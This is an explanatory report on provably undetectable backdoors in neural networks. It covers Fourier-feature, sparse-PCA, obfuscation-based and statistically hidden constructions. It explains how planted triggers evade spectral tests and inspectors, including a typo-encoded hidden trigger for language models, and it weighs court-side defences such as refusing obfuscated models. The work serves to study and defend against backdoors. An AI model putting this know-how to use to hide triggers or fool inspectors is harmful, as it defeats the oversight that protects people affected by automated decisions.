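It would also pass the spectral tests that many backdoor detectors use. A spectral test looks for directions in which a large cloud of vectors is unusually wide, as it often is when someone has poisoned the training data. The pancakes are almost exactly as wide along the secret direction as along any other. Only the fine banding is different, and a slightly wrong guess at the direction blurs the bands until they disappear. Before the work on CLWE, other researchers had shown that algorithms that learn about a cloud only through averages need a superpolynomial amount of work to detect closely related patterns. A modest number of vectors is still enough to determine whether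 the bands exist, and an inspector with unlimited time could find them by trying every direction.

### The backdoor in ordinary Python

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the backdoor with numpy and scipy, two free libraries for routine scientific computing. The main test network had 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key with ten non-zero entries. It classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a backdoor-free network trained on the same data.

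At first the key flipped only 86.9% of answers. The code used the loosest setting that met one of the theorem's conditions, so the projections were only within about a tenth of a half-integer, and the errors added up across 1,200 features. When Collins and colleagues tightened the tolerance to a thousandth, the key flipped at least 99.8% of answers.

They ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the network's behaviour. None showed a difference from an honest network at the usual 5% level. One was a spectral test, which showed no unusually wide directions. They also repeated a basic comparison of the weights and of the behaviour for keys with 5 to 40 non-zero entries, and again found no difference.

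This shows that the mechanism works and that planting it takes no special tools, but it is much weaker evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. The experiment used only standard tests, none of which checked for a hidden periodic direction. Collins and colleagues say that they chose the dimensions for convenience and that these should not be taken as cryptographically meaningful. The theorem's hardness comes from lattice problems in about as many dimensions as the key has non-zero entries, and such problems are easy in ten dimensions. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives further training or evades an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

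### What one marked order gives away

The trigger is the key itself, so if one order leaks in both its original and marked versions, anyone who sees them can recover the key and reuse it. A court, or anyone else with the weights, could then verify the backdoor in seconds by computing ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for each feature. In an honest network, the fractional parts would be scattered between 0 and 1, with effectively no chance that all 1,200 would land near 1/2.

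The key would be less useful than the signature backdoor's verification key for finding past victims. Subtracting bk flips the answer on every order, whether or not somebody altered it, so the flip doesn't show which orders were altered. Investigators would need to have the originals or look for traces of the same shift in many unrelated files. Collins and colleagues suggest that saved logs might reveal such a pattern.

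The construction also requires the reviewer to accept numerical inputs that can change slightly without making the order meaningless, such as the pixels of a scanned page. A typed case number might not work.

The more serious limit is that training does not change the network's single hidden layer. In most modern networks, gradient descent changes the random starting weights in every layer many thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether an undetectable backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive such training. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a detention reviewer built like today's language models.

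### What someone without the key can do

A backdoor gives its owner power only if other people can't do the same thing without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 work includes no check of this for its white-box constructions. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what someone can achieve with the key to the best that any efficient outsider can achieve without it. A strength above one means the key gives a real advantage. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that the CLWE backdoor's strength is below one, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently find perturbations that do better.

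A short calculation makes this plausible. Adding a random shift of length 1/2 to an order moves each feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a turn, which leaves a correlation of less than 1% between the old cosines and the new ones. The reviewer's answer to the shifted order is then close to a coin toss, unless the network is biased towards one answer on unfamiliar inputs. An outsider who can query the reviewer therefore needs to try only a few random shifts to find one that works. The outsider's change is also smaller than the real key, which has a length of at least 2.

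Collins and colleagues' results fit this account. They used random fake keys as a control, to show that only the real key works reliably, and a fake key flipped 48.9% of answers. But an attacker can try several. If the attempts were independent, then for more than 96% of inputs, at least one of five fake keys would flip the answer.

This seems to contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, who wrote that their perturbations, of size about d^ε for a small ε, are far smaller than the √d that naturally occurring adversarial examples require. But √d is a general geometric upper bound on how far an attacker could need to go with any classifier. A particular classifier can be much more fragile, and the cosine network is. The key therefore allows smaller perturbations than the general bound, as the 2022 paper states, but on this network outsiders can find even smaller ones without the key.

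This doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but it makes the backdoor less valuable to a corrupt official. The key still works on every order at the first attempt, without any queries. However, anyone who could experiment with a reviewer this fragile could manipulate it too, and a court could reject it for that reason without checking for a backdoor.

### A version based on sparse principal component analysis

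Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network of ReLU units, which are far more common than cosines. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In their network each feature is ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) with a random Gaussian gᵢ, and the answer is "approve" if the average of the features exceeds a threshold. To plant the backdoor, the trainer draws each gᵢ from

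N(0, I + θννᵀ)

The backdoored starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose variance is slightly larger, by θ, along a secret direction ν with only a few nonzero coordinates. The key holder adds λν, a multiple of that direction, to an order. This spreads out the inner products between the order and the weights. The ReLU cuts off the negative half, so the average rises above the threshold. The backdoor can turn "refuse" into "approve" but not the reverse.

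Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, and the sparse version considers only directions that involve few coordinates. Here the weight vectors do vary more along the secret direction than along others. But the network has only about as many features as the input has coordinates, and with so few vectors, many other directions also appear to have high variance by chance.

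The evidence that this backdoor is hard to detect comes from the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among n people are friends. Someone may then secretly choose k of the people and make them all friends with one another. If k is much smaller than √n, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this second step happened, and most experts believe there is none. An efficient detector for the ReLU backdoor could be used to solve this problem efficiently.

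An outsider does nearly as well as the key holder here too. Suppose orders have length 1, θ = 1, and the key holder adds a shift of length 2 at right angles to the order. This raises the average feature from about 0.40 to about 1.20. A shift of length 2 in an unrelated direction raises it to about 0.89, and an unrelated shift of length 2.83 raises it as much as the key holder's shift does. If the threshold is 0.5, all three shifts turn a refusal into an approval.

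### Pre-trained image classifiers

With Random Fourier Features, an inspector knows the exact distribution of honest models because the algorithm prescribes Gaussian weights. The weights of a pre-trained model instead result from a long process that depends on the data, their order, and many choices by the developers. Nobody can write down the distribution this process produces, so a proof can't be based on comparing backdoored weights with it. An inspector also usually sees only one sample from that distribution.

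Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around this by constructing their own reference distribution. They take a clean image classifier and add random Gaussian noise to some of the weights in its last few layers, keeping the noise weak enough to leave nearly all the answers unchanged. The resulting noisy models are the reference. The backdoored model gets the same kind of noise plus a small extra component along a secret sparse direction in each of those layers. A faint pattern added to the image activates the secret direction in the first of these layers, and the signal passes from layer to layer until the last one turns it into the attacker's chosen class.

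They prove that if sparse principal component analysis is hard, no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored models from the noisy clean ones with an advantage that stays above a fixed positive constant as the layers grow wider. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier definition, which requires a negligible advantage. An advantage that shrinks as slowly as 1/log d would meet the weaker guarantee, and the planted clique conjecture can't support a much stronger one. The proof also assumes that the original classifier is confident about almost all its inputs. In tests, the noisy models agreed with the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

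All the evidence for how well the attack works comes from experiments on three types of network and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the networks assigned 93.5% to 99.6% of marked images to the target class. On a set of traffic signs, the figure was 60.8% to 75.0% and varied widely from run to run. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

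But accuracy fell as well, which could reveal the backdoor. For ResNet-18, a widely used image network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.8% for the noisy clean models and 78.3% for the backdoored ones. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell them apart by running an ordinary test set. The theorem describes what happens as layers grow without limit, and ResNet-18 may be too small for it to apply. For vision transformers, the gap on CIFAR-10 was only 0.2 points.

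The choice of reference has also drawn criticism. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that weights with added noise no longer follow any naturally occurring distribution. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a sound detector must pass every model that behaves cleanly, however odd its origins, and that the noisy models do behave cleanly. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build a universal detector, but the problem is less worrying for a court, which needn't accept every well-behaved model. A court could require the contractor to deliver the weights exactly as training left them, and treat unexplained noise as a reason to refuse the reviewer.

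### Directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues do without artificial noise. Any network that can tell ships from trucks must have directions in its latent space, the space of its internal activations, that separate the two. Their method finds such a direction and strengthens it:

1. Before training, they insert an extra layer just ahead of the output, and then train the network normally.
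2. They fit a simple classifier to the layer's activations for the two classes. The direction that best separates them, with its smaller entries set to zero, becomes the secret key.
3. They multiply the layer's weights by a matrix that increases their variance along the key.
4. They merge the extra layer into the output layer, so the network has its original shape again.
5. They search for a faint change to the input image that pushes its activations along the key.

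The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes, using ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. The mark changed the predicted class from the first of the pair to the second for between 85% and 100% of marked images. Overall accuracy usually fell by a few percentage points at most, though in one case it dropped from 93% to 84%. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for unusually small changes that cause images to be classified as one class, flagged none of the 16.

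They also tested the clean networks on the same marked images. For one pair of blood cell types, the marks fooled the backdoored transformer 89% of the time and never fooled the clean one. In five of the 16 pairs, though, they fooled the clean network at least 80% of the time, so the backdoor added little. Even this comparison favors the backdoor, because Eggen and colleagues designed the marks for the backdoored networks, and an outsider who attacked either network directly might succeed more often. Testing Christ and Gunn's objection would require such direct attacks, and neither Eggen and colleagues nor Choudhary and colleagues report any.

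Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they prove nothing about detection for these networks. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof requires Gaussian weights and a random key, but here the weights follow an unknown distribution, and a capable inspector could estimate the key because it separates two known classes. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is still infeasible in practice, because a trained network already has many strong directions and an extra one looks learned. They don't yet know how strong the added variance can be before detection becomes feasible.

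Their conjecture also assumes that the inspector can't train clean models for comparison, for example because the inspector lacks the data or the computing power. A government that commissions a detention reviewer may well have both, in which case it could train several reviewers of its own and check whether the contractor's output layer stands out.

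## Backdoors in deliberately obfuscated models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues designed a backdoor that works with any classifier, as the signature backdoor does, and stays hidden from an inspector who has the weights, as the tampered starting weights do. They add a signature check to a trained classifier, then scramble the whole model so that no efficient inspector can tell whether the check is there. This only works if honest developers scramble their models in the same way.

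### What indistinguishability obfuscation hides

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can follow how it works. Software companies have long done this informally by shuffling the logic of their code. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares such methods to the Caesar cipher because people regularly break them.

Ideally, an obfuscated program's code would reveal nothing that someone couldn't learn by querying the program. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. A simplified version of their argument uses a program P that contains two passwords, a and b, and a secret message. Given the password a, P returns b. Given a program, P runs it on a and prints the message if the result is b. Someone who can only query P would have to guess a password. But anyone with a working copy of P, however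 scrambled, can feed the copy to itself and read the message.

Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, is a weaker goal that Barak and colleagues proposed instead. Take two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same answer on every input. An efficient obfuscator iO must preserve those answers, and for every polynomial-time algorithm A,

|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| must be negligible

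For example, one program might compute a warrant's age and refuse the order if the warrant is more than 30 days old. Another might add 30 days to the warrant's date and refuse the order if the result is in the past. If someone pads both programs to the same size and obfuscates them, nobody can feasibly tell which is which. But anyone can still discover the 30-day limit by testing, and it might even be readable in the obfuscated code.

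An obfuscator can meet this guarantee if it is allowed to run very slowly. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that it can search all circuits of the same size that compute the same function and output the first in alphabetical order. Equivalent circuits of equal size then produce the same output, so the output doesn't reveal which one was the original. This search takes exponential time, and the hard part is meeting the guarantee efficiently.

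*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum with showing in 2007 that efficient iO is also the best possible obfuscation. Suppose some other program with the same size and function as yours hid a secret. Obfuscating that program could not expose the secret, since anyone who had the program could run the obfuscator themselves. The obfuscated versions of the two programs are indistinguishable, so the obfuscated version of yours hides the secret too.

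### The honest procedure

Cryptographers define iO for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a neural network does arithmetic on real numbers. The honest procedure of Kalavasis and colleagues therefore converts the network to a circuit and back:

1. Train a network f by any method. Its d inputs are numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Convert f into a circuit C that reads only the first k binary digits of each input. If L limits how fast f's output can change as its inputs change, the rounding shifts the output by at most L/2ᵏ.
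3. Obfuscate C.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a network of ReLU units, and release that network.

The last step is difficult because a binary digit jumps from 0 to 1, while a ReLU network's output changes continuously. Near a jump, the network would misread the digit. The construction therefore runs the circuit on 2d + 1 copies of the input, each shifted by a different tiny amount, and takes the median answer. At least d + 2 of the copies are away from any jump, so the misread copies can't control the median. A scanned page with a million pixels needs about two million copies of the circuit.

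### Adding the backdoor

A dishonest contractor follows the same procedure but changes the circuit between steps 2 and 3. The leading digits of the inputs form a message w, which contains everything that matters about the order. The trailing digits, which are normally noise, can hold a seed s and a signature σ.

The contractor picks a secret seed s* of n bits and a pair of signature keys. They also use a pseudorandom generator G that stretches n bits into 2n. The new circuit contains the value r = G(s*) and the verification key vk:

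C*(w, s, σ) = "approve" if G(s) = r and Verify(vk, w, σ) accepts

C*(w, s, σ) = C(w) otherwise

The contractor marks an order by writing s* and a signature on w into the trailing digits. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature would fit in the lowest bits of 640 pixels.

The signature stops outsiders from copying the seed out of one marked order into others, but a signature check alone would not be enough for the proof. The iO guarantee covers only circuits that compute the same function, and a circuit that accepts valid signatures computes a different function from C, because such signatures always exist, even if they are hard to find. The generator solves this problem because someone can switch it off without anybody noticing.

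### Why no inspector can tell

The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

- the honest program, iO(C);
- a middle program, in which r is a truly random string of 2n bits;
- the backdoored program, in which r = G(s*).

The middle program appears only in the proof. There are 2ⁿ seeds and 2²ⁿ possible values of r, so the chance that a random r equals G(s) for some seed s is at most 2⁻ⁿ. If no seed matches, the backdoor can never open, and the circuit gives the same answer as C on every input. By the iO guarantee, no efficient inspector can then distinguish the middle program from the honest one.

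The middle and backdoored programs differ only in how the developer chose r. If an inspector could distinguish them, someone with a string of unknown origin could use it as r, obfuscate the resulting circuit and show it to the inspector. The inspector's verdict would reveal whether the string was random or came from G, which is impossible if G is a good pseudorandom generator.

An inspector's advantage in telling the honest program from the backdoored one is at most the sum of these two negligible advantages, so it is negligible too. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable with respect to the honest procedure. It is also non-replicable, unlike the backdoor in the starting weights.

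The iO guarantee applies only to circuits of equal size, and the backdoored circuit has extra gates, so the honest developer must pad C with idle gates. Kalavasis and colleagues leave this step implicit. A certifier could set an exact size with no room for padding, but a contractor might make room for the backdoor by simplifying the rest of the circuit.

Obfuscation also makes an investigation harder, because investigators can't feasibly extract the verification key and use it to check the archive. But the contractor writes the same seed into every marked order, so if one leaks, investigators can search the archive for the same digits.

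Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could destroy the mark by adding noise to the trailing digits of each input. They say an attacker could modify the backdoor to survive any particular fix, but they don't build such a version.

### Hiding a trigger in text

A reviewer that reads typed orders has no trailing digits to alter. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, meaning a way to hide a message inside another message. It consists of an encoder σ and a decoder σ⁻¹ (here σ is no longer a signature). The encoder takes a prompt t and a string of bits m and returns an altered prompt, from which the decoder recovers m:

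σ⁻¹(σ(t, m)) = m for every t and m

Their example uses typos. Each chosen word is either spelled correctly, which encodes 0, or misspelled in a familiar way, which encodes 1.

A backdoored language model in this setting combines an honest model and a malicious one. It decodes every prompt and behaves like the malicious model if the result meets a secret condition, and like the honest model otherwise. In the construction, the condition is that the decoded bits are a seed s with G(s) = r. The developer then obfuscates the combined model, and the proof that the backdoor is undetectable uses the same chain of three programs. If such a model reviewed detention orders, its malicious part could approve an order and also write a persuasive legal justification for it.

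The backdoor for language models has weaker guarantees than the one for classifiers. It has no signature, because the whole prompt carries the hidden message and the authors saw no clear way to reserve part of it for signing. Anyone who works out the encoding and sees one marked order can therefore reuse the seed. The authors leave non-replicable backdoors in language models to future work.

They also assume that the steganographic function exists without building one. Their formal definition requires only that decoding works, so an encoder that replaced the entire order with gibberish would satisfy it. They mention only in the informal discussion that the altered prompt should still read normally. With the typo scheme, a random 128-bit seed would put about 64 misspellings in the order, which a clerk would probably notice and a spellchecker would correct. Subtler encodings may well exist,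 but the theorem concerns only whether someone can detect the backdoor in the model, so an obvious trigger in the text would not contradict it.

The padding is also a bigger problem here. If the malicious model is a separate network of similar size, the honest developer has to pad their circuit to about twice its unpadded size. An attacker could avoid most of this padding by letting the two models share most of their computation.

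### An unusual honest model

The main objection is that the theorem compares one obfuscated model with another. Nobody trains a network, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network before delivery. The proof therefore doesn't apply to ordinary trained networks, although they are also hard to read.

Some restriction of this kind is probably unavoidable. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that every training procedure allows a white-box undetectable backdoor. For example, if a procedure always produced the same network, an inspector could detect any tampering by comparing the supplied network with that one.

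They defend their choice by pointing out that developers have good reasons to obfuscate. Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source, and many AI companies let customers query their best models but keep the weights private. With effective obfuscation, a company could give customers a working model without revealing how it works, and the customers would pay for the computing. This is a plausible account of what companies would do if they could obfuscate models effectively, but so far they can't.

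### How close obfuscation is to practical use

In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build iO from well-founded assumptions. This settled most doubts about whether iO was possible, but their method runs in polynomial time only in a theoretical sense. According to Buterin, the running times of the schemes with the best security proofs grow faster than the tenth power of the security parameter. That parameter is usually 100 or more, so its tenth power is at least 10²⁰. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, published in July 2026, he estimates that running one of these schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

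In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace one of the slowest steps with simple matrix multiplication, which they estimate makes that step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. Almost all the remaining time goes into a decryption step. The scheme also depends on new, little-tested assumptions about lattices. Buterin considers it infeasible for now but thinks a few more optimisations might make it usable for some purposes.

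Early software suggests how far obfuscation is from practical use. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an interview with two members of the Diamond iO team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. For comparison, a single page of text is about 16,000 bits. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, lists serious gaps in the implementation at that time. It hid only a key inside the program, not the whole program, and its security settings may have been too optimistic. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, aims for at least 64 bits.

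Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) take a shortcut in *HardCODE* by storing a secret key in a tamper-proof chip. They describe their result as the first practical demonstration of iO, and they obfuscated a standard test circuit with six logic gates. A reviewer obfuscated this way would need the chip to run, so a court would receive a sealed device along with the file.

Local mixing obfuscates a circuit by adding junk gates and repeatedly replacing small groups of gates with different ones that have the same effect. It needs neither lattices nor special hardware, but there is no proof that breaking it would require solving a known hard problem. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls it a "wild and risky bet" and notes that many similar attempts have failed. Its developers hope to use AI to compress decades of attacks and repairs into a few years.

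For an AI detention reviewer, local mixing may matter sooner than indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) with a full proof, because a corrupt contractor only needs obfuscation that nobody breaks while the reviewer is in use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and suggest informal obfuscation as a possible way to make them practical.

### Refusing obfuscated models

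A certifier can avoid this problem by refusing any obfuscated model. The backdoor is undetectable only after step 3, so a court that insists on the network from step 1 can look for the extra circuit. A network built from obfuscated logic gates would also look nothing like one produced by ordinary training. If the contractor hid a small obfuscated component inside an otherwise normal network, the certifier could reject the model without working out what the component did. A model that passes this check could still have a backdoor, for instance one planted by tampering with the starting weights.

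A developer may object to sharing a model's weights because they can reveal how the developer built it and sometimes parts of the training data, which for a detention reviewer could include confidential case files. Someone with the weights can also search much more efficiently for inputs that fool the model. These are good reasons not to publish the weights, but much weaker reasons to keep them from a court's inspectors, who can work in a secure room under a duty of confidentiality. Obfuscation also only partly protects the people in those files. Kalavasis and colleagues note that it doesn't stop attacks that use only a model's answers, such as testing whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

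The public can get some assurance without seeing the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes secure hardware that can keep a program confidential and certify that it produced a given output from a given input. Cryptographic proofs can provide similar certificates. Inspectors could examine the plain weights once and record a digital fingerprint of them, and each later decision could carry a certificate that the same model made it. But a backdoored model would produce equally valid certificates, so ruling out a backdoor depends on the original inspection. A detainee's lawyer would have to trust the inspectors and, if secure hardware is used, the chip's manufacturer.

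If obfuscation becomes practical, the certifier could perform it. The contractor would hand over the plain network, and the certifier would inspect it, carry out steps 2 to 4 with their own random numbers and publish the result. The contractor could not then add anything between training and obfuscation, and the public could run the reviewer without seeing its original weights.

Refusing an obfuscated model has a serious drawback only when the developer won't show the plain weights to anyone, because the government may then have to use a less accurate reviewer. That reviewer will make more wrong decisions, some of which will keep people in detention unlawfully. A court can measure those errors on test cases and provide for appeals, but it can't do this for an exception that only the contractor knows how to trigger. For this use, the less accurate reviewer is therefore probably the better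 choice.

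## A backdoor hidden even from unlimited computing power

An inspector with unlimited computing power could detect all the provably hidden white-box backdoors described so far in this report. They could try every direction until they found the Gaussian pancakes, or run an obfuscated reviewer on every possible order. Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) constructed a backdoor that stays hidden even from this inspector, because the weights have almost the same distribution with the backdoor as without it. It also works in networks with many trained layers, but it gives its owner a different and more limited kind of control.

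### The networks it covers

The network must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent standard normal draws, and training never changes them.
- The later layers, taken together, roughly preserve distances. If two lists of numbers leave the first layer a distance r apart, the final outputs are at least αr and at most βr apart. The ratio β/α is the distortion.
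- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition is realistic. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that random compression can roughly preserve the distances between data points, so engineers use it to shrink large inputs with little computation. The third is a minor restriction because computers already store data with limited precision.

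The second condition excludes most ordinary networks. An ordinary ReLU can reduce the distance between two inputs to zero because it replaces negative numbers with zero. The network must use a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01, and no layer after the first may compress its input. A reviewer that ends by reducing hundreds of numbers to "approve" or "refuse" does not meet this condition.

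Bogdanov and colleagues therefore consider networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs. A good network gives similar inputs nearby embeddings. A detention reviewer could use such a network to check identities. Suppose the reviewer keeps a register of people whom a judge has lawfully ordered to be detained. For each new order, it computes the embedding of the attached personal file and looks for the nearest embedding in the register.

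### A vector that the matrix cancels

To plant the backdoor, the trainer first picks a secret vector z, whose n entries are each +1 or −1 at random. They then draw the rows of A so that each one almost cancels z. For each row, the trainer picks a tiny random number b, draws an ordinary Gaussian row g, and shifts it slightly along z:

a = g − ((⟨g, z⟩ − b)/n) z

The inner product ⟨a, z⟩ is then exactly b. For example, if n = 4, z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and g = (0.9, 0.2, −0.5, 1.1), then ⟨g, z⟩ = 1.3. With b = 0, the trainer subtracts 0.325 times z and gets a = (0.575, 0.525, −0.825, 0.775), whose inner product with z is zero. The shift is large in four dimensions, but with n = 10,000 it typically changes each entry by only about 0.01, while the entries are around 1 in size.

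The rest of the training follows the honest procedure. To use the backdoor on an input x, the key holder adds z. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the first layer produces nearly the same numbers as it does for x. The later layers can't increase the difference by more than a factor of β, so the outputs are nearly identical too.

In the earlier constructions a small change to the input flips the answer, but here a change to every entry of the input leaves the output almost unchanged. If a personal file consists of 10,000 coded entries for things like district, nationality and type of offence, moving each code up or down by one produces a different person's file. The reviewer would still match it to the original person in the register, so it could approve an order against someone no judge had ordered detained.

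But the key holder can't choose any two people and make the reviewer confuse them. The vector z is random and fixed before training, so each file x collides with particular partners, such as x + z and x − z. A corrupt official would have to invent the second file, and random changes to every code would probably produce nonsense. On a scanned page, changing each pixel by one is invisible. Adding a larger multiple of z would cover the page with visible noise, but the reviewer would still treat it as the clean page. Both tricks are less useful to the official than turning "refuse" into "approve" at will. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger forms of control.

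### The theorem

The main theorem bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, including every weight, and the strength of the backdoor. Strength here is a ratio. The numerator is the smallest distance an efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs for two different inputs, and the denominator is the largest distance the key holder ever gets between the outputs for x and x + z.

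For every efficient training procedure that meets the three conditions, a backdoored version exists with

distance ≤ about √(m/n)

strength ≥ about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

where "about" hides constants and slowly growing factors. The bound on the distance requires no unproved assumption. The bound on the strength requires certain lattice problems to be hard, since an outsider with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every possibility.

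If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the strength is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 leaves about 10²⁷, which the distortion reduces further. The distance bound is about √(1/100) = 0.1, or 0.13 with the proof's constants included and a suitable choice of b.

A distance of 0.13 makes inspection nearly useless. If a coin toss decided whether a court received an honest or a backdoored model, an inspector with unlimited computing power would identify it correctly at most 57% of the time. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of honest models could catch at most 14% of backdoored ones.

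But 0.13 is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that a simple test has a real advantage over guessing. The inspector sums the squares of all the entries of A. Forcing each row to cancel z removes almost all of the row's variation in one direction, so the total tends to be slightly too low. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one. It varies by about 1,400 between matrices, so a court that used this test on one reviewer would be right about 51.4% of the time.

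This fast test would count as detection under the strict definition of computational undetectability, which allows only a negligible advantage. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for tampered Fourier features because it permits a small advantage, but stronger because no amount of computation can increase that advantage. More samples can increase it. If a contractor supplied 2,000 separately trained reviewers and had backdoored either all of them or none, adding up the totals for all 2,000 would reveal which about 94% of the time.

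### Deep networks

Distortion accumulates with depth. A leaky ReLU with a factor of 0.01 can shrink some distances a hundredfold, so each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. With ten layers and no other distortion, the guarantee in the example drops from 10²⁷ to about 10⁷.

Bogdanov and colleagues give their own example in a corollary, with m = √n and n^(1/4) layers. Each later layer's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it stretches its input, can be as high as 2 to the power n^(1/5), and the strength is still exponential in m. For n = 10,000, this again gives m = 100, with ten layers and condition numbers of up to 79. But if every later layer reached that limit, the formula would give a strength far below one, which guarantees nothing. The corollary describes what happens as n grows, and 10,000 inputs are too few for its worst case. At n =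 1,000,000, about the number of pixels in a scanned page, the same formula gives roughly 2²⁸⁰.

### Honest models contain collisions too

The backdoored matrix is so close to an honest one because honest matrices also cancel some vectors almost perfectly. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible vectors with 10,000 entries of ±1. An honest matrix with 100 rows turns each vector into 100 numbers, typically around 100 in size. Each number has a chance of roughly 2⁻⁹⁹ of being within about 10⁻²⁸ of zero, so the chance that all 100 are that close is roughly 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰. An honest matrix is therefore expected to nearly cancel about 2¹⁰⁰ vectors.

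The trainer's procedure favours some matrices. A matrix that nearly cancels twice as many vectors has twice as many chances to come up, so the backdoored distribution is the honest one reweighted by the number of such vectors. If that number varied greatly between matrices, an inspector with unlimited time could count the vectors and get strong evidence about whether there is a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it varies very little when m is much smaller than n. This is the hardest part of their proof, because the outputs for different vectors are correlated.

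An inspector with unlimited time could list every vector that the reviewer's first layer nearly cancels, and so every possible key to the backdoor. If the contractor planted one, it would be on the list with about 2¹⁰⁰ others that nobody chose. The inspector still couldn't tell whether the contractor had a key, because the list would include possible keys either way.

The signature backdoor puts a circuit in the weights that an honest model lacks. Here every honest model already has pairs of inputs that it confuses, and it matters whether anyone knows one. The weights don't reveal this, because the same matrix can come from a trainer who knows a pair or from one who doesn't. A court would need evidence about the people and the procedure, especially about who chose the random numbers for the first layer.

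### What outsiders can find

The second condition on the network matters most for the proof that outsiders can't use these collisions. Suppose an efficient algorithm could find two different inputs with nearly equal outputs. Because the later layers can't shrink distances by much, the first layer must already have brought the two inputs close together. The difference between the inputs is therefore a list of whole numbers, not all zero, that gives nearly zero when multiplied by A. Earlier work by the same three researchers with Vinod Vaikuntanathan and others showed that finding such a list for an honest Gaussian matrix is as hard as certain worst-case lattice problems. Backdoored matrices are so similar to honest ones that an algorithm that often succeeded on backdoored matrices would also succeed on honest ones often enough to solve those problems.

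Bogdanov and colleagues state the assumption as the hardness of Learning With Errors (LWE), an older problem related to the one behind the Fourier features backdoor. The task in LWE is to recover a secret from many linear equations whose answers contain small errors.

They also tested how well existing algorithms do at this task. They planted a vector in matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, then ran three algorithms that search for rival vectors with entries of −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying the matrix by the planted vector gave a vector of length about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best rival gave a length of 0.03 with 10 rows and 0.13 with 30, hundreds of millions of times longer. A standard test for normality found nothing unusual in any row of the 30-row matrix.

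However, these cancellations are much closer than the theorem allows. An honest matrix with 100 columns and 30 rows almost certainly cancels no such vector to within 10⁻¹⁰, so an inspector who found one by exhaustive search would know that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and think it plausible that no efficient inspector could tell a planted matrix from an honest one, but have not proved it. A trainer can therefore make the collisions closer only by giving up the protection against unlimited computing power.

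### Shoes and shirts

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a full network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten categories. Its fixed first layer compresses the 784 pixels of each image to 256 numbers, and the trained layers turn these into an embedding. A simple classifier is about 89% accurate on the embeddings, while classifiers that use only a weighted sum of the pixels reach at most 84%. A network that meets the three conditions can therefore still learn something useful.

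To make the effect visible, the researchers added an enlarged version of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture was covered in noise, but its embedding was much closer to the original's than another boot's was. They first had to make all the pictures greyer so that the added pattern would not push any pixel beyond black or white. The greying reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

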